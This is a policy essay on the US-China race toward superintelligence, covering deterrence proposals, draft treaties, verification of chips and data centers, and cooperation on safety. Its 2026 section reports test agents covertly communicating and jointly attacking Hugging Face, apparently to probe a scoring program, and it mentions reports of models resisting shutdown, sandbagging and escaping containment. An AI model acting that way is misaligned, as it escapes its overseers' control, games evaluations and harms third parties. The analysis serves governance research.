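The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on how economic relations with China affect national security. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The commissioners define AGI as a system at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but add that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. They want the government to offer AI and data center companies multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon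 to give AI equipment its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

The recommendation doesn't mention loss of control, so the commissioners neither deny the shared danger nor explain how the winner would manage it. They justify the race with the general claim that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour. They also expect little from cooperation. They note that the two governments agreed in late 2023 to limited cooperation on AI and several other subjects, but complain that China kept opposing American policies and didn't change its behaviour.

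Their key findings on AI give surprisingly little support for a race to AGI. According to them, the United States is ahead in advanced chips, computing power and models. They describe Chinese work on autonomous weapons, military decision-making and "cognitive warfare", but mention no Chinese project to build AGI.

The historical comparison is also less encouraging than they suggest. American leaders started the original Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, and learned near the end of the war that Germany was nowhere close to having one. Soviet spies copied the American design, and the bomb's success spurred Stalin's own crash programme.

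### The Paris summit, February 2025

Speakers made both arguments publicly at the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. On the first day Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who had signed the red lines in Beijing, shared a stage with Bengio at a side event. In her remarks, published as *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together* (2025), she repeated a point she had made in 2019 at an AI safety discussion in Beijing that Henry Kissinger attended. She had said that the two countries could keep AI under control if they worked together with the rest of humanity, but that if they used it against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". This is the same-boat argument, which Hinton made in almost the same form four years after the Beijing discussion.

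Fu didn't expect it to succeed. She said that few people saw much promise in US–China cooperation, and she blamed American efforts to block China's technological progress. In an article that month, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), she called such interference a third level of safety concern, after the risks of today's applications and future AI. If rivalry makes loss of control more likely, she has a point. But China would benefit from an end to export controls either way, so an American official would have trouble telling whether she was expressing a safety concern or promoting her country's interest.

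Fu and Bengio also disagreed about releasing models openly, which most Chinese companies favour. Fu thought openness helps people find safety flaws sooner. Bengio agreed but worried that criminals and terrorists would misuse the models. Their disagreement matters for restraint because nobody can take back a model once it has been published.

Vance spoke the next day and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned other governments against excessive regulation and against partnerships with authoritarian regimes. His remark about "hand-wringing" comes from this speech. He treated concern about safety mainly as an obstacle to building, whereas Aschenbrenner had argued that the United States would manage the danger best.

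About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the statement was not clear enough in practice about global governance and did not say enough about national security. So Britain wanted more attention to at least some dangers, while Vance wanted less regulation. China gave up nothing by signing, since the text set no limits on frontier models. The list of signatories is therefore poor evidence of which governments were most worried.

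Vance's tone also makes the change in American policy seem larger than it was. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) consider the new administration's avoidance of the word "safety" the most notable shift, but mainly a shift in framing. Trump started the restrictions on chip sales in 2020, Biden expanded them four times, and both presidents were willing to negotiate with Beijing on a few important matters.

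### Deterrence by sabotage, March 2025

A month later, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), three Americans proposed a strategy in which nobody would win the race. They were Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data. They criticised those who would leave AI companies unrestricted, those who rely on a moratorium, and those who want an American monopoly on superintelligence. They expected China to treat an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence as a threat and attack it.

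Their alternative is a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Suppose state A is about to build superintelligence. If A controls it, A can dominate state B, and if A loses control, B suffers with everyone else. B has a reason to stop A either way, so it doesn't need to know which is more likely. B could start by spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil A's training runs, and as a last resort bomb A's data centers. If A expects B to stop it, A gains nothing by trying to build superintelligence.

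Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position, because large data centers are fragile and difficult to hide. They want governments to make it more stable by building data centers away from cities and stating in advance what would provoke an attack. They also want states to keep advanced chips and model parameters away from terrorists. Countries could still compete economically and militarily, as long as none tried to dominate the others through superintelligence.

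This strategy uses common harm better than the race reply does. B doesn't have to trust A to hold back, as it would under an ordinary agreement, because B can stop A by force. The prospect of a runaway AI makes B's threat more believable, since B would be defending itself. Katzke and Futerman present the same incentive to attack as a reason not to race, while Hendrycks and his co-authors want to base a policy on it.

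Deterrence then depends on B recognising A's project before it succeeds. Nuclear retaliation would follow an attack that nobody could miss, but a system that is improving itself may look from outside like an ordinary training run. B may act too late if it waits until it is sure, while acting on suspicion could lead it to bomb a data center used for ordinary work such as running a bank's software. Better algorithms could also let A reach the goal with fewer chips than B is watching for.

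Sabotage may also achieve too little, because it destroys machines but not knowledge. A can rebuild, spread its work over many sites or move it underground. B's ability to sabotage A could also disappear quickly if A's AI got good at defending networks, whereas a submarine armed with nuclear missiles remains a threat for decades. B would therefore want to strike while it still could. Aschenbrenner predicts this temptation in Situational Awareness, where he warns of a limited window before the leader can no longer be caught.

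The most difficult objection is about credibility. Bombing a data center in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an act of war against a nuclear power. A government might not dare to do it over a danger that its own experts dispute, particularly if its rival advanced through slightly better commercial models every few months, none of which would justify a war. Quiet cyberattacks are a more credible threat but less effective. The strategy would probably deter a sudden, conspicuous attempt to build superintelligence, like the one the commission recommended, but it is less clear that it would affect how companies are actually developing AI.

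### Winning the Race, July 2025

The Trump administration published its plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI, which it compared to the space race. It promised to remove regulations, speed up data center construction, sell American AI to allies and enforce export controls against China more strictly.

The administration acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. It wanted the government to test frontier models for national security risks, including help with biological weapons, and to fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems. It argued that this research was needed because engineers don't fully know how these models work, which makes them hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. Its plan treated unpredictability as a problem of military reliability and didn't discuss whether people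 might permanently lose control of a model.

So the plan lacks what makes Aschenbrenner's version of the race reply persuasive. He wanted a lead so that the leader could slow down, but the administration never said it would use its lead that way. It also encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models, which Chinese companies can download and build on. That may help win customers, but it gives away part of the lead.

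### How long is the American lead?

When Aschenbrenner wrote, Chinese companies seemed to be well behind. He noted that a leading Chinese model, Yi-Large, had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release. Estimates made in 2026 put the gap at only a few months. In May, Edwards and Emberson put open-weight models 4 months behind closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put two Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks.

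If these numbers measured the whole gap, Aschenbrenner's plan would fail by his own standard. The six-month delay he suggests would use up all of a four-month lead and leave one month of a seven-month lead. He considers a two-month lead far too short and a two-year lead healthy, and the estimates are much closer to two months.

But neither number measures the whole gap. Edwards and Emberson compared open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but some are American, and Chinese companies also keep some models closed. The British institute tested only two Chinese models, and only on cyber tasks. A company can train a model to do well on one kind of test, so the gap could be small on cyber tasks but larger in scientific research.

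Both estimates also leave out unreleased models. An American company that uses its best model internally for several months before releasing it is further ahead than its products suggest, and a Chinese company could do the same. American companies also have about five times China's share of the world's AI chips, so they can run more experiments and more copies of each model. That advantage would grow if AI systems took over much of AI research. This suggests that the true lead is probably longer than 4 to 7 months, but nobody has shown that it is anywhere near two years.

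A lead of a few months would also represent more progress if AI research sped up. If research suddenly went twice as fast, a company four months behind would lack advances that now take eight months to develop. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a small lead could become decisive, but it makes the lead harder to use for safety, because each month of caution would mean giving up twice as much progress.

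How Chinese companies keep up matters as much as how far behind they are. An American slowdown would also slow them down to the extent that they learn from American papers, open models and chatbots' answers, which would make restraint more effective than the race reply assumes. But to the extent that they make their own discoveries, they would catch up with American companies and pass them. Aschenbrenner also believes that China can steal the key algorithms unless American laboratories improve their security. Such a theft could eliminate the lead overnight, whether or not anybody slowed down.

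Finally, several competing companies hold the American lead, not the country as a whole. They are close behind one another, and one that paused for six months would probably lose its place to an American competitor before a Chinese one. Aschenbrenner's answer is that the government should take charge of the work. Under the current system, a lead over China would give time for safety only if someone made all the leading American companies slow down together.

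### Is China racing for superintelligence?

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, describes a view common among American policymakers and think tanks, that whichever country reaches something like AGI first will win. This view assumes that China is racing too, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the evidence for a Chinese state effort to reach superintelligence first is weak. He wrote that China clearly wants to be strong in AI, but that its government has concentrated on using AI throughout the economy. He worries that the American story of a race gives companies an excuse to avoid regulation, and that it could eventually persuade Beijing to start racing.

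His opponents' writings support him more than one might expect. Situational Awareness never claims that China was racing for superintelligence in 2024. Aschenbrenner writes about what will happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI", and advises Americans to assume that it will. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes Xi as betting on high-tech industry to replace an older growth model based on infrastructure and cheap exports. That is an enormous ambition, but a country could achieve it without superintelligence, using AI that is good at running factories.

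Fu similarly wrote that American companies lead in cutting-edge models, helped by enormous capital, while China leads in applying AI in the real world, helped by its manufacturers and large market. She had a diplomatic reason to make China sound unthreatening. But the shortage of chips gives her account some independent support, because a government that can't buy enough of the best chips has good reason to concentrate on uses that need fewer of them.

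The distinction has limits, though. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI. A more capable general model is also better at ordinary business tasks, so Chinese companies could approach superintelligence without an order from Beijing, as American companies have done without one from Washington. And a government can change its priorities quickly, as Stalin did after Hiroshima.

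Aschenbrenner and Ó hÉigeartaigh disagree less about China's aims in 2024 and 2025 than about what would change them. Aschenbrenner thinks that advances in AI will alert Beijing whatever Americans say, so the United States may as well prepare. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks American behaviour could decide whether China's aims change. Both causes probably matter, and a public Manhattan Project would combine them. If the United States wants to keep its lead, it has some reason not to announce that the winner will dominate the world.

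### What Chinese officials say about the danger

A country might decline to race for superintelligence because it fears the technology or because it doesn't believe in it. Only fear would help the same-boat argument. In July 2026, MIRI collected favourable Chinese statements to show that Beijing is willing to cooperate. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Andrew Yao, who helps lead China's AI safety institute, has called for attention to "existential risks" and expects sufficiently intelligent models to deceive people. By July 2026, Xi himself had called for measures against loss of control.

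MIRI chose these statements to make a case, and they differ in value as evidence. Yao is a scientist giving his own opinion. Ding spoke for the government, but he didn't specify what danger he meant by the rhino, and he may have been thinking of trade and technology restrictions as much as AI escaping human control.

Wasil and Durgin compared public statements from the two countries in 2024 and found experts in both who feared intelligence explosions (very rapid self-improvement by AI) and systems that escape human control. One was Fang Bingxing, an important member of China's security establishment who is often called the father of its internet censorship system. He wrote in 2020, years before the danger became a diplomatic subject, that AI systems might come to defend a "right to survive" and harm people to do so. Because Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme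 risks, their method can show that such concern exists in China, but not how common it is. They describe the Chinese scholars who fear an existential threat as an influential minority.

Siddiqui and colleagues read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in the original languages, including laws, technical standards and company reports. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. The two countries largely agreed about transparency and reliability, and partly about bias, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities. There was some concern in the Chinese documents about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but these dangers were discussed much more widely in the American ones.

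Chinese authorities also classified dangers differently. A state-linked institute that tests models put hazardous chemicals under "content security", the same heading as gambling and pornography. A 2024 draft standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft omitted them. This fits Chan's view that the Communist Party worries most about what AI might say to its citizens.

### Are the statements cheap?

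Sceptics answer that such statements are easy to make, and that a country that is behind would express fear whether or not it felt any. This objection applies strongly to speeches at the United Nations or Davos, but less so to instructions to Chinese companies, because American officials are not the intended readers and the government has little to gain by frightening its own engineers.

One such instruction, a security standard quoted by Wasil and Durgin, suggests that Chinese regulators had noticed the risk of losing control of AI but were ready to enforce specific rules only on censorship. It tells companies to treat with caution any model able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and leaves the details to them. By contrast, it requires companies to suspend a user's service after three illegal or "unhealthy" requests in a row, or five in a day.

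The committee behind that standard was more specific in a framework it published in September 2026. According to MIRI, it wrote that AI was showing a trend towards recursive self-improvement and that its development might exceed human control. It listed disobedience and deception among the risks of AI models, and covered industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately did badly on tests or broke out of their containment. This is the best written evidence so far that Chinese technical policy now includes this danger. Still, a standards committee doesn't decide national strategy, and describing a risk is much easier than making a profitable company accept limits because of it.

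Beijing could signal concern more credibly by requiring its leading companies to delay a model that failed a test for loss of control, or by letting foreigners see the results of such tests. A government that was only pretending to be afraid would have little reason to do either.

American statements are open to the same objection. Of the 189 American passages that Siddiqui and colleagues analysed, 161 came from executive branch documents, especially Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, after they had finished their analysis. A Chinese official who had relied on it as evidence of what Washington believed would have been wrong within two years, as Vance's speech in Paris three weeks after the revocation showed.

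## Whether an agreement could be checked, and what can be done without checking

Governments that distrust each other's statements can try to check each other's conduct. For AI, that mostly means checking hardware. Developers need data, algorithms and computing power, but only computing power has a physical form that outsiders can find and count. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of factories.

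An inspector could not see the algorithms. Peter Barnett of MIRI estimated how much computing power developers had needed to invent the techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two prominent models. About half took less than the computing power of eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need bigger clusters, which are easier to find.

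The purpose of a computation is hard to see from outside, since training a model and serving customers look much alike. Even a perfect record of a training run would not show whether the model was dangerous. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that inspectors could confirm that a model met a technical rule without anyone knowing whether the rule made people safer.

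### What the draft treaties would require

The strictest detailed draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about four times as many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. States would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The United States and China would run the system together, possibly for decades.

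Other proposals are less strict. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four that set a limit, two of which set it at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would allow development above a threshold under rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits.

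Scher and colleagues admit that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to sign their treaty, under which the United States would also give up its lead. They think that if the United States and China alone stopped, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A bilateral deal would therefore not meet the condition of effective restraint unless the two countries could get everyone else to join or hold them back.

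### Counting and locating chips

New chips are the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data center. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work today because nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips, and because the parties could halt production at the few existing factories as a last resort.

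Chips already in use are a bigger problem. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. A state that planned to cheat could set chips aside before it signed an agreement, or buy them through intermediaries.

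A chip can also help to prove its location. Trusted servers in known places send it a message, and it signs the reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that an owner who extracts the key can have another machine answer in the chip's place. They think chips first need better protection against tampering.

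*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing verification methods on American export controls before using them for an AI agreement. This would give engineers practice, but Chinese officials would first encounter the technology as a tool for denying them chips, and might then be less willing to trust it in an agreement.

### Inspecting data centers

If governments let them in, inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. States have already agreed to intrusive inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspections of any facility at short notice with no right of refusal, though no state has ever requested one.

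Undeclared sites are harder to check. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. One with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In a 2025 test, Joshua Clymer's software recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their estimate of what satellites can find rests on this one study, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

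Those results also assume that nobody is hiding anything. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Electricity records are of limited help, because cryptocurrency mines also draw a large, steady load. MIRI's limit of 16 chips is therefore about 600 times smaller than the smallest site that satellites reliably find, and enforcing it would depend almost entirely on tracking chips and on informants.

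### Recording what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what they are doing. The main proposals differ in their equipment but follow roughly the same steps:

1. The operator declares every large job, including its code, its data and the model it produced.
2. A recording device takes a fingerprint of the data involved. This is a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the data but would change if anyone altered them.
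3. Inspectors later pick some of the jobs. The operator sends the real code and data to a neutral data center, which both countries have built and from which neither can extract the other's secrets.
4. The neutral data center checks the fingerprints, repeats part of the job and reports whether it followed the rules.
5. Inspectors add up the hours that the declared jobs needed. If these account for nearly all the time the chips were available, there was no room for a secret training run.

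This design could ease a problem found in the race models, where learning how capable a rival is can make a race more dangerous. The neutral data center would report whether a laboratory had kept its promise without revealing how capable its AI systems were. But the center would have to be extraordinarily secure, because it would hold both countries' most valuable secrets.

The fingerprints could come from security features inside the chips or from taps on the cables between them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think engineers could design, build and install external devices in as little as several months of focused work. New security features inside chips would take several years, because factories would have to replace much of the existing stock. A suspicious government also couldn't fully examine a finished chip without destroying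 it.

A cheater could disguise training as answering customers' requests, tamper with a sensor or declare code written to fool the check. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around both kinds of equipment until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart propose a cruder method that wouldn't require access to anyone's code. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to customers but not the huge volumes of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Better methods of training across distant sites would gradually weaken this limit too.

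Working verification equipment still covers only a few racks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design for recording all traffic in and out of a data center. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot that reruns declared jobs on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the start-up Lucid Computing runs test racks that a government-funded team tries to defeat, and the team publishes its successes. Amodo also supplied the equipment for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which uses measurements of the current flowing into an H200, including when the chip was training a model while declared to be serving customers. Amodo would profit from a market for such tools, so the adversarial tests of Lucid's racks are a better guide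 to whether they work.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't verify rules on data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that most methods need years of research. The two judgements aren't fully independent, because Scher also contributed to the Harack report. If Hinton is right that superintelligence could arrive within the next few years, verification may not be ready in time.

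### Interviews, whistleblowers and spies

Whistleblowers can reveal a new algorithm or the purpose of a secret project, which checks on chips cannot. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them ready to use. Scher cites as an example the American financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He suggests states could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

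Inspectors could also interview researchers and look for contradictions. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough to interview regularly. Lie detectors wouldn't add much, since their reliability is unproven. For declared companies, he proposes resident auditors like those the United States has kept at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and software that searches a company's code for forbidden research.

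These methods fail if a project is small and its staff are loyal or afraid. The Soviet biological weapons programme was huge, yet its details stayed hidden until a laboratory director defected. The methods would also work better in the United States than in China, because a Chinese engineer who spoke out would risk far more than an American who talked to a journalist or a senator. American officials could therefore reasonably fear that whistleblowing would expose mainly American violations. If AI systems take over most AI research, there will be fewer people who could report violations.

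Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission. They can intercept messages, recruit informants and follow payments for chips or staff, and they already do such work. But an agency that hacks a laboratory to check whether it is keeping a treaty looks the same as one that is stealing its models. The agency may also be unable to show other countries its evidence without exposing its source. The SALT agreements dealt with a milder form of this problem by barring each side from interfering with the other's satellites, but it is hard to imagine the American or Chinese government agreeing to tolerate the other's hacking.

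Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three methods each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, at least one would catch it 87.5 percent of the time. In practice, the failures would not be fully independent, because a small and isolated project would be harder for satellites, informants and hackers alike to find.

### A training cap when algorithms improve

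If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly 40 percent of its peak, a thousand H100s would reach MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ operations in 29 days.

How much cheating matters depends on how fast algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Its data end in 2023, before models that reason at length and before AI did much AI research, so the current rate could be higher.

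The next table shows what a secret site could do in six months. The last three columns give its lead, which is how long it would take for algorithms to improve enough that a law-abiding rival could match the secret model with a training run at the cap.

| Secret H100s | Size of run | Lead at 1.8× a year | Lead at 3× | Lead at 5.3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 times the cap | none | none | none |
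| 1,000 | 6 times | 3.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 10,000 | 63 times | 7.0 years | 3.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 100,000 | 630 times | 10.8 years | 5.9 years | 3.9 years |

A site with 1,000 H100s is too small for satellites to pick out, yet at the middle rate it gives a lead of 1.7 years, within the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thought could be decisive in superintelligence. But MIRI's cap is so low that the secret model would use only about 1.6 times as many operations as DeepSeek-R1. A lead over a rival's new models matters much less if both sides can still use older models that are just as good. Larger sites are more worrying, but they are also easier to find.

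Faster progress reduces the time a cheat gains from extra chips, but it also makes the cap less effective. After three years at the middle rate, a legal run would achieve as much as one 27 times larger would today, with a plausible range of 6 to almost 150 times. To hold capabilities steady, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²² operations. A cluster of 16 H100s, which anyone could lawfully keep without monitoring, would need five years to reach the original cap but less than ten weeks to reach the new one. It would need about ten months if progress were at the slow end of the range, and 12 days if it were at the fast end.

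This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. A state could also break the ban in secret, since half of the techniques Barnett studied needed fewer chips than MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of about seven. But some improvements work differently at large scale, so a small secret project might gain less than the average rate suggests.

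A cap that inspectors could check would therefore work for probably a few years before the parties had to tighten it beyond what anyone could enforce. That might be long enough for a pause meant to solve a specific safety problem, but a halt lasting decades would also require the research ban to hold.

### Safety in parallel

Some kinds of cooperation need much less checking. Harack and colleagues think agreements to share knowledge about AI's risks can be verified today, as long as the country sharing the knowledge can tolerate the chance of misuse. In July 2026, Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, built a policy around this kind of cooperation.

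*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own systems safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other did. Sheehan would treat a binding agreement as a bonus. Officials and outside experts would exchange warnings about new threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or evading human control. The United States has more experience with such tests, while China has more experience with regulation, including mandatory registration and testing of models. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from China's methods without copying its censorship.

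Sheehan doesn't ask either side to trust the other. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, their American counterparts can often tell from a long technical conversation whether the officials have thought about it. This is better evidence than a speech, because expertise is hard to fake. But people who understand a risk may still not show restraint, as when Soviet scientists who understood biological weapons very well broke the ban on them.

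Xiao proposed a more detailed agenda that September. Its first subject is misuse of AI by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. The two governments could agree on categories of critical infrastructure to protect, write voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities, and adopt compatible methods of labelling AI-generated content. The second subject is malfunctions of frontier models. A joint technical group would meet regularly to discuss them and compare methods of testing and incident reporting. The third subject is AI's wider effects on society, including on children and employment.

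Xiao also wants emergency contact points between government agencies, similar to the incident channel the two governments agreed on later that month. Xiao had warned in an earlier article, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), that a government might mistake another country's AI failure for an attack. A contact point could prevent that even if the two sides agreed on nothing else.

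Sheehan and Xiao differ on export controls. Xiao wants both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Sheehan says Washington should walk away if Beijing offers safety measures only in exchange for chips, because a government that treats safety as a concession will not carry out the measures well. The positions are compatible if Xiao is asking only for better timing, but an American administration could hardly promise to schedule its export controls around a dialogue.

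### Whether sharing safety methods helps the rival

Sheehan has a rule of thumb for deciding what to share. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he would want even an adversary to have it. The rule is sensible, but there is no agreed scale for either percentage, and a government would have to estimate both before it knew what its rival would do with the technique.

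The risk of sharing depends on what is shared. Sharing a test for whether a model evades control does little to make models more capable, but a developer could train a model to pass the test without making it safer. For that reason, Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep part of their tests secret. A test for whether a model can design pathogens is riskier to share, because a detailed description of the task may help someone perform it. Sheehan would keep talks about such tests more general. Methods that make a model more reliable are the hardest to share. Verification equipment, such as a tap on a network cable, is among the easiest because it doesn't improve a model.

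Partial safety improvements can also backfire even when they don't add to capability, as the race models showed. Suppose "25 percent safer" means the chance of a catastrophe falls by a quarter. In the earlier worked example, a fall from 16 to 12 percent would be enough to turn an assurance problem into a prisoner's dilemma. But if the two states were going to race anyway, they would run a quarter less risk. Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now, so on his own assumptions he is right to favor sharing safety improvements. Someone who believed a mutual slowdown was close would have more reason to hesitate.

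### Whether parallel effort slows a race

Sheehan concedes that his approach may prove insufficient, and it almost certainly is insufficient for slowing a race. A government acting out of self-interest will take precautions that leave it better off, such as protecting its models from theft. But it won't delay its best model by six months while a rival catches up, and the danger Hinton describes may require that kind of precaution.

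He does expect an indirect effect. Without information, each government will assume that the other is ignoring safety to win, and will be tempted to do the same. Seeing a rival's tests and safeguards could reduce that fear, but it could also increase it if the rival turned out to be careless or closer than expected. The benefit therefore depends on both sides having reassuring evidence to show.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to misuse, Xiao's first subject, because neither country has to slow down to stop a terrorist. But governments often can't tell who carried out a cyberattack, so neither country could be sure that the other was respecting a negative list. Xiao's proposals on misuse also leave out open-weight models, and the agenda mentions responsible release practices only under malfunctions. Restricting open-weight releases would deprive Chinese companies of one of their main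 ways of winning users abroad.

Parallel effort could do more about the race if it included preparing for verification. Either government could pay for research on network taps or start tracking chips without waiting for the other. Harack and colleagues also recommend building AI data centers away from sensitive military equipment, so that foreign inspectors could one day visit them without seeing other secrets. The American think tank IFP wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. None of this would slow anyone down now. But if the equipment takes five years to develop, governments that wait until they want an agreement will have to sign without checks, as they did with biological weapons in 1972, or not sign at all.

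## 2026: AI incidents, the calls to slow down and the replies

Before the summer of 2026, governments had to judge the danger of losing control of AI mostly from experts' predictions. Then AI agents from American companies attacked real computer systems without being told to. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser.) If visible danger brings rivals together, these incidents should have had some effect that autumn on the American and Chinese governments and on the companies racing each other.

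### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents found an unauthorised way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026). Some ran experiments that hurt their own chances in the test but helped the group. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

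Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Anthropic had a similar problem to OpenAI's. Its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported in July.

The break-in was a poor test of the same-boat argument's claim of common harm, because one American company's software had attacked another American company and China lost nothing. Chinese officials could also learn from it both that AI agents can act against their makers' wishes and that American companies have built agents that are very good at hacking. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, emphasised the second lesson in his September warning about American models.

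Xiao saw a reason for cooperation instead. She wrote in early September that an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai had helped to contain the incident. Her account is imprecise, since she describes a single escaped agent and METR counted hundreds. Even if she is right about the model, using it was hardly cooperation between rivals, because whoever did so would not have needed help from Z.ai or permission from Beijing. Its use does complicate Hinton's case for banning the release of open-weight models, because it would show that defenders can use them too.

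Distrust grew during the same months. According to Xiao, the release of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 led to accusations in Washington that Chinese firms were copying American models by training on their answers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions. China's national software vulnerability database then reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

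### Pauses and new releases

Companies also act on the race reply when they compete with each other. In January 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei was still arguing that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

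The reasoning is that a company which stops while others continue loses its influence without making anyone safer. But the policy makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is when the leader already takes the fewest precautions in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

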